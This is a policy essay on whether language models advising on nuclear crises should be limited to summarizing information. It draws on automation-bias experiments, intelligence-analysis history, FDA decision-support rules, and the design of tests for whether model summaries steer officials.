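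Across the experiments, the degree of automation correlated with performance at an average Kendall's tau of 0.51 while the aid worked and −0.34 after it failed. Kendall's tau measures the correlation between two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. In the six experiments that compared aids on either side of the boundary between analyzing information and selecting an action, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. The information-only rule draws its line at this same boundary, so the result seems to support the rule strongly.

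The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems. Tau measures how consistently performance fell as automation increased, but not how far it fell. "Failure" also meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the work by hand. The researchers counted following wrong advice separately, as a sign of poor situation awareness (how well people understand what is going on). A crisis staff could lose its model to a cyberattack or a power cut, but a plausible and misleading summary is probably the more common danger.

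The study-by-study figures also suggest that only two of the six experiments, both by the same group in Berlin, measured performance after a breakdown. In one of them, by Manzey and colleagues, performance dropped only with the most automated aid, which carried out the repairs as well as recommending them. That is one stage later than where the rule draws the line.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and experts might do better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness improved.

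Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the simulated plant failed, but the crews' computerized procedures never did. They add that the study had only eight crews in each condition, and that its test of situation awareness measured whether crews knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' ratings of how far automation took them out of the loop fitted the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues concede that few studies have used real operators in realistic settings, and regard the question as open.

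Both findings can be right. For a president's staff, an unexpected move by the rival is like the broken valve, and experts with good computer support may cope with it well. A misleading summary is more like a faulty procedure system, which the power plant experiment did not include.

### Wrong diagnoses and automation bias

Manzey and colleagues' experiment also produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the rule. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One aid only diagnosed each fault, another also listed the necessary repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student agreed. A fourth group had no aid. The researchers expected automation bias to grow with the degree of automation, but it appeared to a similar extent with all three aids. With about 14 students in each group, they could have missed a modest difference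 between the aids, but they did find that a diagnosis alone was enough to mislead people.

Checking the diagnosis was not hard, since for most faults the students only had to click on two to four readings, which each stayed on screen for ten seconds. In two earlier studies with much the same task, 21 percent of participants in one and 75 percent in the other acted on a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid make a mistake.

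In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues identified three ways people come to follow a wrong diagnosis. Some do not check every relevant reading. Some see a reading that contradicts the aid and decide to trust the aid anyway. Others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. In the crisis file, an adviser might never open report 11, on the faulty infrared satellite, might read it and dismiss it as a technicality, or might read every word without connecting it to the heat reading in report 6. A log showing that someone opened all twelve reports would therefore not prove that anyone had checked the summary.

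Keeping the raw data in view does not guarantee that people will act on it either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a cockpit study in which a computer sometimes prompted student volunteers to do the wrong thing. They erred on about 65 percent of those prompts, although the flight instruments in front of them contradicted the computer. The prompts were commands, so the result is mainly evidence against recommendations, but it also weakens the idea that attaching the original reports to a summary is a sufficient safeguard.

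In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a much larger and more varied group of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too heavily, and the tendency leveled off among people who knew the most. Many senior officials probably belong in the middle group, although this was a survey of the general public. The information-only rule would allow the advice given in this task, because identifying an aircraft as hostile is part of analyzing the situation and is separate from deciding how to respond.

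A small simulation run for an undergraduate thesis more closely resembles a nuclear crisis. In each of five scenarios, 113 people, split into three groups, read 25 warning indicators about North Korea and had 105 seconds to decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. Two of the groups also saw what they believed was a language model's assessment. In the final scenario, the indicators did not look alarming, but this assessment gave a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

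| Group | Launched in the final scenario |
|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 8.8 percent |
| AI assessment, reliable in the earlier scenarios | 31.4 percent |
| AI assessment, clearly wrong in one earlier scenario | 9.1 percent |

The percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the whole effect comes from about eight extra launches. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same warning from a human analyst, so some people may have deferred as they would to any confident adviser.

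The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the recommendation, because the recommendation always appeared with the 67 percent figure. People who had found the AI reliable also raised their estimates of the danger. If the figure alone caused that, removing the recommendation would have prevented only some of the launches, or perhaps none. A fourth group that saw the figure without the recommendation would have tested the information-only rule directly.

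One earlier mistake by the AI brought the launch rate back almost to the level of people without the AI. Manzey and colleagues likewise found that failures changed people's behavior more than good experiences did. As language models improve, staff who see fewer mistakes in ordinary work will have less reason to keep checking. Planting mistakes in exercises could restore some of that caution.

### Evidence without a verdict

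Besides showing only status, an aid can withhold a recommendation by giving the user reasons without a conclusion. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, where people made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. A recommendation with an explanation improved their decisions, but they learned nothing from it. The same was true when they made their own choice first and saw the AI's afterward. When they saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion, they made more accurate decisions than without help and also learned about nutrition.

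Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people thought harder about the explanation because they needed it to decide. If that is right, the information-only rule does more than limit the damage from bad advice. An adviser who has worked through the evidence will understand more of it by the third day of a crisis than one who has accepted conclusions. But choosing a meal is easier than advising in a nuclear crisis, and the explanations in the study were sound. An explanation that omitted the most important fact might mislead a careful reader as much as a careless one.

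Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a similar design called "evaluative AI". The person names the possibilities worth considering, and the machine supplies evidence for and against each without recommending anything. An adviser could ask what in the crisis file suggests an exercise and what counts against one. The model would list the airspace notice, last year's drill and the umpires as evidence for an exercise, and the informant's claim as evidence against. The adviser could then ask the same about an attack. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes a program with a related aim, REASON, at the US intelligence community's research agency. REASON is meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions to improve their arguments.

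Miller's design lets people choose the possibilities, which helps when a model has settled on one explanation too early. The model still judges which evidence supports each possibility. Fuel trucks fit an attack and a realistic drill about equally well, so a model that lists them only as evidence for an attack has made a mistake. A better answer would list them under both possibilities or as weak evidence for telling the two apart. The design also depends on the adviser thinking of the right possibilities. An adviser who asks only about an attack and a drill might never ask whether a sensor was broken.

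Evidence on both sides also takes longer to read and weigh than a recommendation. People who have only a few minutes may prefer the recommendation, or ask a colleague for one.

### How long it takes to check a summary

The case for status information relies on the user being able to notice when it is wrong. For a summary, that depends largely on how long the reports behind it take to read. Adults read nonfiction silently at about 240 words a minute, so if each report in the crisis file has 500 words, each takes about two minutes.

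| Material | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One summary | 300 | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| Two opposed summaries | 600 | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| One summary and one full report | 800 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| All twelve reports | 6,000 | 25 minutes |
| A file of 200 reports | 100,000 | About 7 hours |

An adviser with an hour before the president's meeting could read all twelve reports and have 35 minutes left to think. In a launch-on-warning case, nobody would have time to read them all. An hour would also be too short to read 200 reports, and a crisis that has lasted several days may well produce that many.

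Checking only what the summary says is quicker. A 300-word summary has perhaps 15 sentences. If each one links to the right passage and takes half a minute to check, an adviser can check them all in seven and a half minutes. The adviser would catch an invented claim or a "possible" that had become "likely", but not the omission of report 11, because no sentence in the summary would link to it.

To find omissions, an adviser has to look over the whole file, but not necessarily read it. The staff could attach a list describing each report in about 15 words, including the reports that the summary leaves out. That adds 180 words, or 45 seconds of reading. An entry such as "Satellite operators: false heat readings since yesterday" would be enough to make an alert adviser ask about the third launcher. The list has to be complete to be useful, so ordinary software should generate the entries from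 the file, and the model should write only the descriptions.

Advisers could also divide the reading. Four people with three reports each would finish in a little over six minutes. The person reading reports 4 to 6 would have the heat reading and the bulletin that repeats the informant's claim. The person reading reports 10 to 12 would have the warning about the satellite, and a colleague would have the three reports that name or describe the informant. The advisers would have to compare notes to find either problem, and noticing such connections was much of what they wanted from a summary.

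To check a recommendation, an adviser would need everything required to check a summary, and would also need to know which options the model had evaluated, what outcomes it had predicted for each, and how it had weighted the harms. A summary is therefore easier to check, which is a fair argument for the rule. But the practical difference is small for the president, who may have a minute or two for each document, because neither will be fully checked unless someone else has already done it.

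### From instrument readings to prose

Much of the older evidence concerns physical facts, such as whether ice is on the wing or the tail, or how many miles away an enemy unit is. Engineers could therefore say that an aid was right 70 percent of the time. A summary of twelve reports can't be scored this way, because much of it is interpretation. For example, the sentence "Satellites have recorded signs of activity at three launchers" is accurate for the crisis file, but it misleads the reader about how much is happening at the base.

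In the icing experiment, a pilot with a wrong status display could also feel how the aircraft was shaking, and so had a chance to notice the contradiction. An adviser who reads only a summary has no comparable outside evidence. If every sentence in the summary is accurate, even the linked passages will match it. The advantage of status displays probably depended in part on what pilots could feel, so a summary should offer less protection than the displays did.

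The benefit of having to choose is more likely to carry over. An adviser who gets no recommendation still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that the summary doesn't explain why the rival would announce a drill before an attack. The nutrition experiments also support this. The rule will probably reduce mistakes in weighing options, but do much less about a slanted account of the evidence.

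Another difference is that each experimental aid did one job, so a pilot could not ask the status display how to recover from the stall. Probasco and colleagues, who reviewed mostly American AI products for military commanders, found that many combine situational awareness with planning and prediction. Some demonstrations showed a single language-model assistant identifying enemy units, analyzing intelligence, generating courses of action and sending commands to a remote vehicle. They warn that a conversational interface encourages operators to think of the system as a human companion and to use it for tasks that nobody has tested. They recommend limiting such a system to a defined set of tasks. The information-only rule does that, provided the model declines when the adviser asks what to do.

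The comparison also has to include what people do without an aid. In a survey reported by Bragg and colleagues, 93 percent of 386 regional airline pilots detected ice mainly by looking for it, although they cannot always see surfaces such as the tail. An aid that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having, as the break-even figure for icing shows, but a nuclear staff can't calculate its own break-even point without knowing how often summaries are misleading and how much harm each mistake would do.

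Staff can make a summary more like a status display by asking for statements that resemble instrument readings. For example, "A photograph taken at 06:10 shows fuel trucks beside two launchers" gives a time, a source and something visible, while "The rival is preparing its launchers" gives only a conclusion. Leaders also want to know what the evidence means, so intelligence reports cannot consist entirely of observations. But a model could put the observations first and mark the interpretation separately, so that an adviser with only two minutes to read would know which sentences to question.

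## Intelligence and medicine: two fields that separate informing from recommending

American intelligence analysts work under something close to the information-only rule. The CIA says publicly that it makes neither policy nor policy recommendations, and its analysts have followed that convention, more or less strictly, since the late 1940s. American medical law instead distinguishes software whose reasoning a doctor can check from software that a doctor would have to trust. Nobody designed either rule for language models in a nuclear crisis, but both have been in use long enough for some of their faults to become clear.

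### Kent's case for distance

Sherman Kent, a historian at Yale, spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner. After the war, the State Department took over the branch and divided its researchers among the bureaus that made policy for each region. Kent resigned over this in 1946 and wrote a book on how to organize intelligence. Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, calls it probably the most influential book on American intelligence analysis.

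Kent thought analysts should stand behind decision-makers "with the book open at the right page" and point out facts they might be neglecting. If asked, analysts could also compare courses of action, but "without indicating choice". His main reason was that a researcher who works for a policy bureau knows which conclusion the boss wants. Good management could stop a bureau from overloading its researchers with trivial questions, but Kent thought only a separate organization could stop the boss's preferences from influencing their judgment.

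He thought intelligence was worthless if nobody used it, and he considered it a greater danger for analysts to be too far from policy than too close. He wanted analysts to keep asking policymakers what they needed to know, but to report to someone else.

In the crisis file, an officer who asks a language model for "all signs of an attack" is in the same position as Kent's boss. Kent's remedy, which applies to staff rather than to the model's output, would be to have people with no stake in the alert level write the requests.

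### Kendall's objection

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run Latin American research at the CIA's immediate predecessor, agreed with little of this. In *The Function of Intelligence*, Kendall (1949) reviewed Kent's book and accused him of treating the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" (quoted in Davis), which analysts read out to planners. Kendall thought leaders needed to know what they could change. A useful analyst would identify what would determine whether Charles de Gaulle took power in France and how outsiders could affect it, whereas predicting that he would take power in six months was no use.

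In the crisis file, "The rival is probably holding a drill" is the kind of prediction Kendall disliked. He wanted predictions like "The rival will probably confirm the drill if the president telephones, and will probably raise its own alert level if the president raises ours." This second kind is more useful, and it comes close to a recommendation to telephone.

Kendall also argued that the most important part of the job was giving elected leaders the knowledge that forms the "pictures" of the world in their heads. If so, whoever supplies those pictures influences the decision, even without giving advice. Kendall welcomed that influence and wanted able people to exercise it. A critic of the information-only rule could conclude from the same observation that a machine shouldn't supply the pictures at all.

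His other complaint was that analysts who had to stay out of domestic affairs never considered any American policy except the current one. The crisis file has a related gap that even a perfect summary would not fill. All twelve reports concern the rival or the sensors watching it, and none mentions what the president's own forces have been doing. If the president's bombers began flying near the rival's coast two days ago, the rival's order to bring crews to "readiness" could be a response. A staff that keeps intelligence strictly apart from policy might omit that explanation because it belongs to another department.

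Davis found little evidence that the two men really debated, and practice at the CIA has since moved between their positions. Most analysts kept their distance from policymakers in the 1960s and 1970s. Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis from 1982 to 1986, wanted every assessment to spell out its implications for American policy and preferably to identify an opportunity or threat. Analysts who disliked this quoted Kent against him.

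Davis thought an analyst could combine the two roles by working in a policy office for a day or a year, provided nobody presented the results as an intelligence assessment. Colleagues can see when an analyst moves to a policy office, but a reader might not notice if a language model switched from answering as an analyst to answering as a policy aide within one conversation.

### The daily briefs on Iraq

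The convention failed badly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a 90-page National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgment, which held that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Both claims were wrong. The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the short daily briefs the CIA had been sending to the president and other senior officials were more misleading than the estimate. It called the briefs "more alarmist and less nuanced", though they drew on much the same intelligence.

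The commission saw only a limited sample of the president's briefs. None of the faults it listed was a recommendation:

- Some headlines were more alarming than the articles beneath them, and the articles were too short to leave much room for doubt.
- Repeated reports on one topic looked like confirmation even when they came from the same source.
- Some articles credited several sources for claims that rested very heavily on one.
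- Information from a known fabricator appeared months after an official notice had discredited him.
- Some articles dismissed contrary evidence as a "cover story" without giving a reason.

Readers' questions made the repetition worse. The WMD Commission explained that when an official asked about a brief, the answer often went out in the same format. One official's strong interest could produce a series of briefs, and other readers might take their number as a sign of the topic's importance, even if nobody had slanted anything. A language model that circulated each of its answers to the whole staff would have the same effect, and it could answer far more questions in a day.

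Aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy were the main evidence for a nuclear program. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in uranium-enrichment centrifuges and set aside the fact that they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated that as further deception, so almost no evidence could have counted against the theory. Someone who began with the same suspicion could dismiss the crisis file's conversation about umpires as staged for eavesdroppers.

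The long estimate discouraged people from reading past the summary at the front, while its thickness made that summary look well supported. Attaching all twelve reports to a model's summary carries the same risk, because an adviser who opens none of them may trust the summary more than if they weren't there.

### What the convention still achieved

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments, and it concluded that analysts had told the president what they believed. This finding gives Kent some support, although it relied partly on analysts' own accounts, and the commission also concluded that their working environment did not encourage skepticism. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence, as Silberman acknowledged in remarks reprinted in the White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2005).

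A more definite benefit of keeping claims separate from advice is that it helps people learn from errors, even if it doesn't prevent them. The briefs made claims about Iraq, so after the invasion investigators could search the country and find which claims were wrong. Advice to invade would have been harder to assess, because it would also have depended on what the war was worth.

The convention also left the decision with people who answered to voters. The WMD Commission wanted to preserve this. It said analysts should tell officials when a planned statement conflicted with the intelligence, then let the officials decide whether to make it.

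But the same division lets a decision-maker blame the people who supplied the information. In November 2005 the White House quoted the commission's criticism of the daily briefs to rebut the suggestion that the president had seen better intelligence than Congress. Kent had joked about intelligence officers escaping the consequences instead, when he guessed that the Light Brigade's intelligence officer was among the survivors of its charge. With a language model, officials could blame a supplier that cannot resign or testify about what it believed.

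### The present standards for analysts

Two years after the commission reported, the intelligence agencies received common standards for analysis. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It prohibits shaping an assessment to advocate a policy but does not explicitly forbid recommendations. Most of the rest is about how to inform people well.

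Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including their access, motives and possible bias. They should separate reported information from assumptions and judgments, assess plausible alternative explanations, and acknowledge important contrary evidence. Daily crisis reports should note any change in judgment.

Analysts have to express likelihood in terms with fixed ranges. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "unlikely" 20 to 45 and "very unlikely" 5 to 20. "Possible", which models and people interpret so differently, isn't on the list. Readers can still misunderstand the listed terms. In the survey described earlier, the median reader took "unlikely" to mean 20 percent, the bottom of the official range. If an analyst writes "unlikely" to mean 40 percent, that reader will think the danger is half as likely as the analyst does.

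The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is likely." The rule is meant to prevent the kind of confusion that the radar warning of October 1979 could easily have caused.

Both invented summaries of the crisis file pass Kent's test, because neither indicates a choice. But they fail Directive 203, because each omits important evidence on the other side and neither states a likelihood in the required terms. A reviewer who had the twelve reports could mark both summaries down for this.

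But a model would have to do more than summarize to meet the standards. Under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments, so a good analyst working on this file would estimate how likely an attack is, weigh the drill as an alternative, and name the evidence that would change the assessment. A strict information-only rule would bar a model from doing any of this. Human analysts have considerably more freedom to interpret than the rule would give a model, but detailed standards govern how they use it.

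Some of the standards also encourage the faults in the daily briefs. Analysts should put a clear main message first, which helps a busy reader, but an alarming headline also meets that standard. They should also address "opportunities for action", much as Kendall and Gates wanted. Instructing a model to follow Directive 203 would thus encourage it to come closer to making the recommendations that the information-only rule forbids.

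Enforcement mostly comes after publication. Agencies review samples of their work, train analysts every year, and have officials who hear complaints about bias. None of this would reliably catch a bad summary an hour before the president's meeting. The results of a review also depend on who does the grading. One of the main drafters of the 2002 estimate told the WMD Commission that it still deserved an A, long after its findings had begun to prove wrong.

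### The exemption for medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software, and can require a company to get clearance or approval before selling them. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians decide. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a product qualifies only if it meets all four of these conditions:

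1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

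The third condition combines the information-only rule's two categories. The FDA treats a discharge summary, a list of treatments and a list ranked by priority all as support for a professional's decision. By default, software fails this condition if it gives one specific output or directive, because the FDA regards that as replacing the professional's judgment.

The FDA's September 2022 guidance applied that view firmly. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that a product counted as a device if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, or if it supported time-critical decisions. The law firm Frier Levitt recalls critics complaining that developers had to build artificial choices into their tools even where medical guidelines supported a single best course. A rule that favors lists over single answers gives software companies a reason to add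 straw-man options, as Kissinger said government departments did.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise qualifies. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and history. The law itself has not changed, so such software is not exempt. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the guidance gives examples of "clinically appropriate" but no definition. The number of recommendations has not been a very stable criterion. The National Law Review notes that only a year before loosening these positions, the FDA had defended some of them when it rejected a petition against them.

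Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth but kept its overall approach. The move makes the reasoning clearer, because a doctor probably has no time to review an urgent recommendation. The FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias, both when people follow bad advice and when they fail to act because no alert told them to. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical", though its examples help a little. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may benefit from the new policy, but not if it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours.

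### Two lists of drugs

The FDA describes two hypothetical products that rank approved treatments for a patient by analyzing results in a database of clinical studies. One ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks depression treatments. In both cases the decision isn't urgent, and the doctor can see which parts of the patient's record the software used.

Both programs produce a ranked list, but only the depression program is regulated as a device. The cancer program is exempt because it explains how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarizes how strong each study is, and points out which ones best match the patient. It also shows the basis for the ranking and the warnings on each drug's label. The depression program doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies, or show the warnings.

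Urgency alone can exclude a product. Software is a device if it analyzes a patient's records for a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), and sounds an alarm, because it gives a specific diagnosis and the clinician has to respond at once.

### Both tests on the crisis file

The intelligence convention limits the adviser's role, while the medical exemption depends on whether the user can check the output. The table applies Kent's limit and the medical requirement for independent review to outputs a language model might produce from the crisis file.

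| Output and timing | Does it avoid indicating a choice? | Can the reader check it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A alone, an hour before the meeting | Yes | No, the reports are missing |
| Summary A with all twelve reports and a note on the sensor faults, an hour before | Yes | Probably |
| The same package, eight minutes before missiles could land | Yes | No |
| An "attack likely" alarm in those eight minutes | Yes | No, as with the sepsis alarm |
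| Ranked options with reasons and all the reports, two days before a decision | No | Probably |

The tests give different results in every row but the second. Kent's limit allows an alarm that nobody can verify, while the medical test allows a ranking that a staff has two days to scrutinize. In a nuclear crisis the alarm seems more dangerous, which favors the medical test. But that test would also prohibit many summaries that the information-only rule permits in the last minutes, when leaders would most want them.

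Following the FDA's advice on the fourth condition would also have exposed the main faults in summary A. The FDA recommends that software alert the user to missing, corrupted or unexpected data, which in the crisis file would include the six hours of lost radio traffic and the infrared satellite's false readings. An instruction not to recommend anything would not have revealed either problem.

The legal test also has weaknesses. It depends on whether the developer intends to make review possible, not on whether anyone does the reviewing, and the students in the space capsule experiments often skipped checks that took seconds. Access to the sources may not make review possible either, since an adviser with all twelve reports still couldn't learn from them that report 4 came from the same informant. The FDA also wants a plain explanation of how the software reached its recommendation, but a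 language model's explanation of its own summary may be as unreliable as its explanation of a translation. Covington lists AI among the subjects the 2026 guidance doesn't address, though the guidance does mention AI techniques in passing, as one of the methods a developer might need to describe.

The medical conditions on inputs suggest another boundary. Software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings from a scan may benefit from the new policy, but software that analyzes the scan itself still counts as a medical device. Similarly, a model could summarize an analyst's written description of the photograph in report 5 without interpreting the photograph. A crisis staff might want that restriction because a misreading of an image is hard to detect once it has been written into a summary.

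### Limits of the medical comparison

The exemption assumes a trained user. Software that gives patients the same kind of support remains a device, because patients are not health care professionals. Intelligence specialists on a president's staff are trained users, as clinicians are, but presidents generally are not, since they are not required to know how reliable an infrared satellite is. By this reasoning, the same summary could be acceptable for an analyst and unacceptable for the president.

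Secrecy also makes claims harder to check. A doctor can read the full report of a drug trial, but an adviser may never learn who an informant is. Directive 203 addresses this by having analysts describe a source's access and motives without naming the person. That helps readers weigh a claim, but they might not be able to tell when two agencies have described the same person in different words.

Medical evidence is also rarely meant to deceive. The FDA expects reference material in exempt software to come from sources such as peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines, or others that people have verified to a similar standard. Almost nothing in the crisis file would qualify. A rival may plant false reports, so Directive 203 lists deception among the things analysts should consider. Even this precaution can mislead them, as it did with the aluminum tubes.

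Failing the medical test also has a different consequence, because the sepsis alarm is not banned. Once its maker satisfies the FDA's requirements for a device, hospitals may use it in the urgent cases that the exemption does not cover. A nuclear rule that borrowed the test would need some equivalent review, or it would prohibit whatever advisers had no time to check.

Such a review would have few nuclear crises to draw on. A hospital can compare its sepsis alarms with what happened to patients, count the misses and adjust the threshold. A tester needs about 300 independent cases without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system misleads people less than 1 percent of the time. A large hospital could plausibly collect that many within months. Ten nuclear crises without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent at the same confidence level, and most countries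 with nuclear weapons have had fewer than ten.

The outcomes would also often be unclear. If a model's summary suggests an attack, and the president then raises the alert level and nothing happens, the staff may never find out whether the rival backed down or was only holding a drill. They could instead test the model on 300 invented files, but the people who wrote the files would also have decided the right answers.

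## Writing, testing and enforcing the rule

Nobody can test a model against the information-only rule until someone writes down what the rule forbids. Drafters could restrict the words a model uses, the tasks it performs, the documents it contributes to, or the effect it has on readers. Each approach allows something harmful and forbids something useful when applied to the crisis file.

### Four ways to word the rule

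| Draft | Wording | Wrongly allows | Wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ban | "A language model may not tell readers to choose an option or call it better than the others." | "Telephone 84, wait 71, alert 45, strike 9." | An accurate translation of the rival leader's message, "You should telephone me before you do anything." |
| Function ban | "A language model may not rank options, score them or forecast how another state will react." | "Waiting for new photographs is not possible." | "If our aircraft enters the closed airspace, the rival will probably fire on it." |
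| Limit by use | "No document for people making or advising on an employment decision may contain text from a language model." | An analyst's memo, in the analyst's own words, that relies entirely on summary A | A machine translation of the rival leader's message at 3 a.m., when no interpreter is available |
| Effect test | "A language model's output may not measurably change what readers choose, compared with reading the full file." | "Telephone the rival," if nearly every official would have telephoned anyway | A summary that reveals the shared informant, if most readers of the full file miss it |

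The word ban is the easiest to enforce, because software can search every output for phrases such as "should be considered" before anyone reads it. That would catch much of the accidental advice that Peters and Chin-Yee found in a few percent of summaries. Drafters could fix the translation problem by exempting advice that the model attributes to someone else. But a model could then write "some officials would favor a higher alert level" when no official had said so, so the exemption would have to require a link to the document containing the advice. The ban would still miss the scores, because they contain no advice in words.

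A function ban needs a list of functions, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes one from a February roundtable with more than 60 specialists. They sorted nuclear uses of AI into research, situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. They thought research might be among the less risky uses, while support for decision-making could carry extreme risks. If a government banned language models only from decision-making, planning and force direction, summary A would still be allowed because it belongs to situation monitoring.

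Prioritization is especially hard to place on such a list. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, treats prioritizing targets as decision support that follows criteria commanders set in advance. It requires human approval for recommendations that would affect operational or weapon systems. Ranking reports by urgency would presumably not need that approval, although the ranking could determine what a leader reads.

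The limit by use avoids these disputes about tasks, but taken literally it would forbid auto-complete in a word processor, which Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives as an example of an entirely uncontroversial use of AI in nuclear command. The limit also depends on knowing which documents will inform an employment decision, which is becoming harder. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the Pentagon's strategy for linking data across its forces relies on AI to organize and analyze incoming information, and one of its aims is to bring NC3 into the same network. An analyst writing about conventional forces on that network may not know that the nuclear staff will read the result.

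The effect test is the only draft that would forbid summary A because of its slant. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) proposes a broader threshold of this kind, under which no AI failure may lead to miscalculation or raise the risk of a catastrophe. Steering is easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe, but the effect test cannot separate harmful influence from helpful influence without a standard for what readers should have concluded.

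A government could combine the drafts, for example by running the effect test before buying a model, using the function ban to decide what each office may do with it, and applying the word ban automatically to every output. The limit by use makes most sense in the last minutes before a decision, when nobody has time to check anything, and even then it should exempt urgent translations.

### A test for steering

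To measure steering, a government could recruit officials with relevant experience and sort them into sets of three with similar backgrounds. It would then randomly assign one member of each set to each of three groups. One group reads all twelve reports. Another reads a summary by a staff officer who had an hour to write it, and the third reads a language model's summary. Everyone has 30 minutes, and nobody learns who wrote the summaries. Each official then states the chance that the rival is preparing an attack and chooses among waiting, telephoning, raising the alert level and striking.

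The model group should read several summaries from the same model, because one may be unrepresentative. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models often changed their answers when asked again. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that the least consistent model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 25 percent of escalation prompts, and the most consistent on 72 percent. Scale AI recommends shuffling the options, varying the country and the wording, and reporting each scenario separately. Without separate results, a model that exaggerates the danger in one file and plays it down in the next could show an average effect of zero.

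Test conditions should also resemble a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo, suggests testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. A summary may mislead operators several days into a confrontation even if it would not mislead them when rested.

Suppose 180 officials take part, with these invented results:

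| Group (60 people each) | Chose to raise the alert level or strike | Average stated chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full file | 18 (30 percent) | 25 percent |
| Human summary | 21 (35 percent) | 28 percent |
| Model summary | 27 (45 percent) | 34 percent |

Readers of the model's summary chose to escalate 15 percentage points more often than readers of the full file. But the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from −2 to 32 points, so the model may have had no effect or may have doubled the share of officials who wanted to escalate. The stated probabilities are more informative because they show shifts in opinion too small to change a choice. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for the 9-point gap in those probabilities runs from about 2 to 16 points, which excludes zero.

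If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of two groups that choose to escalate, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 reflects a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and a 20 percent chance of missing one that does. Each group needs about 160 officials to detect a rise from 30 to 45 percent, but about 1,370 to detect a rise from 30 to 35 percent. Detecting the smaller rise would take more than 4,100 officials in all, which is probably more people than advise on nuclear use in any country.

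Fewer officials would be needed if each read more than one file. If 80 people each read six files, two in each format, they would supply 160 choices per format. Comparing each person's choices across formats would also keep lasting differences between cautious and bold people from affecting the results. But an official who discovers a shared informant in the first file will look for one in the second.

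A small test also favors whoever wants the model approved. With 60 people in each group, the test would miss an increase in the share from 30 to 45 percent about 60 percent of the time. A better rule would require evidence that the effect is small. For example, it could approve a model only if the whole confidence interval for the effect lies within 10 percentage points of zero. The test would then need about 440 people in each group to give even a model with no effect an 80 percent chance of passing.

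### Choosing a neutral baseline

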